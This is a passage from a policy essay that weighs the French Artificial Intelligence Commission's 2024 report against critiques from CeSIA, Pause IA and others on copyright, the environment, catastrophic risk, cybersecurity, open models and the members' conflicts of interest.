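Bouverot answered that European rules already let authors permit or refuse the use of their works, and that greater transparency would help them exercise this right. She admitted that AI companies might still evade the rules. The proposed negotiating platform was meant to deal with this. Rights-holders could use it to bargain collectively, which would help individual writers or illustrators who have little hope of negotiating alone with a large AI company. But a company that has already copied their work has little reason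 to use the platform unless it must disclose its training material or faces legal action.

The Commission also had a cultural motive for making French works available. Bouverot worried about models trained mainly on English-language material and wanted to use the archives of the Institut national de l'audiovisuel, which preserves French radio and television. Authors could share that aim and still object to the terms, since a model trained on French literature may benefit the language while reducing translators' income. Simonnet told the 2026 employment hearing that translators were already reduced to correcting machine translations and were suffering as a result.

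La Quadrature du Net objects to the copying because it regards the Web as a common good that technology companies have appropriated. Paying individual authors would therefore address only part of its complaint. The CGT also considers data a common good, but wants the wealth from AI to return to workers through wages, authors' rights or both.

The use of creative works in AI training was still an open issue in the 2025–2026 parliamentary session. A speaker at a public hearing on AI, recorded by the Assemblée nationale, said that the Senate's culture committee had discussed it the day before.

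### The environment

The co-chairs conceded much of the critics' case on the environment. At the March 2024 hearing, Senator Ghislaine Senée asked them whether anyone had checked the plan against France's climate targets and the available energy, water and rare earths. Bouverot did not cite any such check. She regretted the Commission's thin treatment of the subject and told OPECST that little data existed on AI's environmental impact. She wanted companies to publish more so that buyers could consider the environment as well as price and performance, and she favoured smaller, more specialised models that consume less.

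Aghion thought AI could also help save water and energy and make it cheaper for companies to become greener. That is possible, but the savings depend on how people use AI, whereas a data centre consumes electricity as soon as it opens. The lack of data is a weak excuse, because the plan called for many more data centres and simpler procedures for building them. The Commission could at least have estimated their consumption under a few different assumptions.

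The procedures themselves soon became disputed. La Quadrature du Net criticised a bill on simplifying economic life, which parliament was debating in 2025, because it would let data-centre builders get around local planning and environmental protections. It said that the growth of data centres in Marseille had already delayed the electrification of the docks, so cruise ships continued to pollute the neighbourhood of Saint-Antoine. The deputy Hendrik Davi was slightly more cautious at the Assemblée nationale in April 2026, saying that employees of the grid operator Enedis had told him the docks and the data centres were bound to compete for electricity.

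The CGT wants democratic bodies to settle such conflicts and does not think the government has learned much since 2024. On 18 June 2026, the CGT (2026) complained that a draft agreement on AI in the civil service barely mentioned the environmental impact of mass deployment.

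## Did the report play down the dangers of AI?

The AI Commission discussed the dangers of AI in several chapters, but it wrote mostly about the systems of 2024 and budgeted very little for studying more powerful ones. CeSIA and Pause IA criticised the report mainly for this. The report's text supports some of their charges, but others are overstated.

### The two critiques

CeSIA responded first, with a note called *Pour une IA française tournée vers l'avenir* ("For a forward-looking French AI"). CeSIA describes its mission as reducing the risks of AI through education and information. It created a series of training camps that others have repeated about a dozen times worldwide. It also teaches what it calls France's first and only accredited AI safety courses, including one at the École normale supérieure, whose board Bouverot chaired.

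Pause IA published its counter-report, *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France"), some time after the co-chairs appeared in parliament on 26 March 2024. Its title parodies that of the Commission's report. It deals mainly with the risk from advanced AI, but also covers jobs and artistic creation. Maxime Fournes was the lead author, and volunteers put in about 400 hours. The Commission, by comparison, had thirty members and rapporteurs and six months.

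Fourteen experts and five organisations supported the counter-report. The experts could endorse individual sections, and they did not endorse its recommendations. Their support therefore adds credibility to particular criticisms but does not show that they agree with Pause IA's policies.

### The statement on extinction

The chapter "Should we be afraid of AI?" opens with an error. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission wrote that 60 experts and celebrities had signed a declaration in the spring of 2023 that made preventing human extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear conflict. The footnote cites "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, but the sentence about extinction comes from a statement that the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published two months later. Hundreds of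 people signed the statement and tens of thousands signed the letter, so the figure of 60 is wrong for both.

The critics were right about this, and the mistake matters more than most wrong footnotes. The open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The statement did not ask for a pause, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The Commission's readers therefore did not learn that some of the people building the most advanced AI considered extinction a serious possibility, only that some "world-famous personalities" had caused a stir.

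The Commission answered that today's AI would not end humanity. This was reasonable for the models of early 2024, but the signatories were worried about later ones. The Commission asked for vigilance about those and a capacity to test the most advanced models, but it thought AI that surpassed people at everything might never exist.

It also compared the fear of AI with earlier fears of trains and electricity. Some of these were imaginary, such as the idea that the speed of trains would blind passengers, but others were real and the authorities dealt with them. The comparison works for most of the risks in the chapter, such as biased recruitment software or invented legal cases, because people can notice the harm and correct it. It does not work for extinction, because nobody would survive to correct the mistake. But the critics cannot point to a past case either, and a government has to decide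 how much to spend on a danger whose probability nobody knows. The Commission could have made that argument, which would have been stronger than the one about trains.

Public opinion was already cautious. The Commission cited a 2023 Ipsos survey in which 68% of French people thought AI development should be paused, with even higher figures in China and the United States. It treated this as a sign of how people perceive new technology and did not discuss whether they might have good reasons. In a 2026 OpinionWay poll for CeSIA, 8% wanted France and Europe to develop AI faster and 42% wanted to slow it down sharply or pause it for a time, according to CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*. The two surveys asked different questions, so the lower figure does not show that support for a pause has fallen. CeSIA also has an interest in the result. Still, 62% of respondents wanted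 AI to put safety, rights and ethics first, against 21% for performance and innovation, even though the country's experts had called for a race against time.

### Did the Commission foresee more capable AI?

The Commission did anticipate more capable systems, so the charge that it did not is too strong. It devoted a chapter to whether France should prepare for AI "that's smarter than us", and concluded that it should. It expected models to reason, do mathematics and generate convincing video, and thought personal assistants would probably help people with every task by the end of the decade. It expected robots to spread more slowly, because tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines.

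It said much less about autonomy, meaning AI that carries out long tasks without a person checking each step. The assistants in this chapter do tedious work and support people's decisions. The chapter also describes a bad future in which information bubbles weaken democracy, workers feel out of place and a few companies take most of the wealth. These problems come from how people use AI or who owns it. The Commission did not consider a system that pursues a goal its developers never intended, which is the main worry in AI safety. A chart elsewhere in the report lists "critical emergent behavior" among the risks, but the accompanying text does not explain the term.

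Aghion told the parliamentary office OPECST that AI can improve itself and called it an extraordinary tool for research, with opportunities for growth. He did not mention that this capacity for self-improvement worries safety researchers, because a system that helps to build its successor could make progress too fast for anyone to supervise.

The Commission thought that machines would overtake people gradually and that the timing was uncertain. Gradual progress can still be very fast. METR (2025), an organisation that tests advanced AI, measured the pace in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It used the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

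At that rate the horizon more than triples in a year. The Commission had recommended reviewing France's AI strategy every year, or every six months if innovation remained very rapid. Even with the shorter interval, AI could handle tasks nearly twice as long at each review as at the previous one. The critics were therefore right that France needed to prepare for more autonomous systems, and sooner than the Commission's picture of helpful assistants suggested. However, METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and people may still be able to control a model that can program for a long time, so the figures don't settle the question of extinction.

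### Cybersecurity and open models

Pause IA and CeSIA had a point about cybersecurity, but their complaint that it received only two sentences is true of just one chapter. There the Commission wrote that criminals were already using generative AI to produce convincing forgeries, but that nothing suggested the technology would permanently change the balance between them and the people who protect us, "provided the latter are able to seize these technologies". The Commission also mentioned cyberattacks in the summary, and in the chapter on evaluation it called for tools to detect attacks that target AI models or use them. But none of its 25 recommendations explicitly addresses cybersecurity, so it provided no budget for helping defenders adopt these technologies.

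ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, was less relaxed about the dangers. In *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, it warned that AI helps attackers automate and personalise their attacks, which makes defence more complicated. It also doubted that the defenders were ready. On 11 February 2025, the second day of the AI Action Summit, it ran a crisis exercise with AI developers and security specialists because it thought the two groups did not cooperate enough (ANSSI, 2025).

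Seven weeks before the Commission reported, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the following two years. It expected AI mainly to improve the methods that attackers already used.

This partly supports both sides. Defenders already know how to resist many of these methods, and a two-year forecast does not show a permanent change in the balance between attackers and defenders. But many organisations do not follow good practice, and attackers who can try more targets at lower cost will find more of these organisations. That is a good reason to spend money on ordinary security, but two sentences of reassurance were unlikely to persuade a minister to do so.

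The Commission also saw no evidence that open models create greater biological or cyber risks than closed ones. For biology, it cited an experiment by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which people planned attacks with and without a language model. It cited no study for cyberattacks. Criminals can misuse closed models too, but a company can cut off a customer it catches doing so, while it cannot recall an open model that people have downloaded.

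The Commission accepted that open models reduce the cost of producing disinformation by 70%, but argued that restricting new ones would not help because models with this ability were already widely available online. That is a good argument about abilities that are already widespread, but it does not apply to a future model that can do something dangerous for the first time and might still be kept closed. The benefits of openness that the Commission listed, such as outside inspection and easier entry for new companies, are real. They make it difficult to decide whether to restrict open models, and the Commission made that decision look easier than it is by considering only the models of its time.

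### Recommendation algorithms

The critics complained that the Commission neglected recommendation algorithms, which determine the posts, videos or articles a person sees. These algorithms are probably the form of AI that influences the most people every day.

The Commission wrote in its summary that social networks were undermining political systems, and Bouverot told OPECST that society had recognised some of their risks too late and should not repeat the mistake with AI. Both statements treat social networks as an earlier problem that offers lessons for AI, although AI already selects what appears on them.

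The chapter on information quality has the same gap. The Commission described fake news sites, programs that plagiarise journalists, and a vicious circle in which models learn from ever poorer material. It also feared that personal assistants would enclose people in information bubbles. It proposed labelling AI-generated content, tracing where information comes from, and investment in combating faked images and copyright infringement. These remedies concern the production of content and would not change how a platform decides what to show to millions of people, even if every item were accurate and written by a person.

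This criticism seems fair. The commission may have seen no need to discuss recommendation systems because the EU's Digital Services Act already required the largest platforms to assess their risks, but it did not give this reason in the chapter. Elsewhere, it made proposals on other subjects that European law already covered, including competition and the transparency of training data.

### Safety research, evaluation and a world organisation

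CeSIA and Pause IA also accused the Commission of saying nothing about AI safety research. In its chapters on risk and evaluation, the Commission did not propose a research programme on keeping advanced AI under control. It wanted to double public research on AI in general, and some of that money could have gone to safety, but it did not ask for this.

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission did want France to be able to test AI systems independently of the companies that sell them, partly to examine the most advanced models and anticipate new risks. It also described "red teaming", in which independent testers try to make a system misbehave, and said experts did not yet agree on how to do it thoroughly. Most of its examples were more ordinary, such as invented facts, sexist results or leaked personal information. It presented standards partly as a way for companies to win customers'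 trust and enter new markets.

The Commission proposed only €15 million for evaluation over five years, about one euro in every 1,800 of the total budget and less than the €20 million for training creative professionals in AI. It also called for "ongoing and ambitious forward-looking work" on how AI was developing, which is close to what the critics wanted, but did not name this work in any of its 25 recommendations.

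The report's most ambitious answer to the dangers of AI was its proposal for a World AI Organization. States and intergovernmental bodies would hold half of the seats, and representatives of research, companies, public-interest bodies and local territories would share the rest. Its scientific reviews would resemble those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A separate body with strong guarantees of impartiality could handle standards and audits, so that companies would not simply write their own rules. Campaigners for AI safety often ask for something similar, and critics should give the Commission credit for proposing it.

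But the Commission did not design the organisation mainly to prevent catastrophes. It noted with some regret that arguments about existential risk had prevailed at the British summit of November 2023, and it wanted the French summit to focus more on the benefits of AI. The French summit did not found the organisation.

Within France, the Commission opposed putting a single authority in charge of the EU's AI Act. Two months before the Commission reported, the think tank Institut Montaigne had argued for a French AI authority in *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024). The Commission preferred to leave supervision to the existing regulators, who know their sectors, and to give them shared testing facilities. An AI tool in a hospital raises different problems from one in a bank, but a general-purpose model belongs to no sector, so its most serious risks may not clearly be any regulator's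 responsibility.

France partly filled this gap in 2025 by creating INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security. It brings together the cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE and the state's centre of expertise on digital regulation. According to Campus France, the government created it without setting up a new legal structure. INESIA resembles the shared capacity that the Commission had recommended, and it gives the critics a public body whose stated purpose includes AI security. How much it can do depends on the staff and money its members provide.

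### Conflicts of interest

Critics attributed the Commission's mild view of the dangers partly to its membership. They objected to Yann LeCun of Meta, Joëlle Barral of Google, Arthur Mensch of Mistral, and the former minister Cédric O, all of whom had links to companies that build large models. None of the fifteen members was listed as holding a post in AI safety.

O's case is the most awkward, because the government's list described him only as a consultant and former minister. When he appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026, its chairman, Philippe Latombe, said that O had become a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023 and had advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. In the record of the hearing, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O* (2026), O himself speaks of having co-founded Mistral. He was therefore working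 for the company the whole time the Commission sat, from September 2023 to February 2024. Two of the Commission's fifteen members were Mistral founders, but readers of the official list could identify only one of them as such.

The companies stood to gain from several proposals. The France & AI fund and the tax credit for renting computing power could both have helped Mistral. The judgement on open models also suited Mistral and Meta. The Commission itself pointed out that both had partly opened their models.

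Other proposals went against the same interests. The Commission asked for binding international standards and a tougher competition policy towards the digital giants, naming Google and Meta. The four members also could not outvote the other eleven, though they may have had more influence than their number suggests on technical questions, where the others would naturally turn to the people who built the models.

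It is also hard to separate the members' interests from their convictions. LeCun was already one of the world's best-known sceptics about extinction risk. O told the Assemblée nationale in 2026 that money was the first obstacle to European independence in technology, and that regulation would always come too late unless Europe had strong companies of its own. He may well believe this, but an investor in AI would also be expected to say it. The conflict of interest is a reason to check the conclusions that favoured members' companies, though it does not prove any of the Commission's conclusions wrong. The reasoning on open models is among the weaker parts of the report.

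The Commission's safeguards did not really address the problem. It cited its members' personal capacity, the majority consensus, and open and adversarial discussions. It declared its independence from the state but did not mention independence from companies. Its chapter on method contains no declarations of interest and no rule that members should withdraw from discussions affecting their employers. A short list of interests would have been easy to include and would have answered much of the criticism in advance.

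These statements were in the original report, so they were not a reply to anyone. Neither the Commission nor its co-chairs seem to have published a reply to CeSIA or Pause IA. The English edition, from May 2024, still attributes the extinction statement to the wrong organisation and to 60 signatories.
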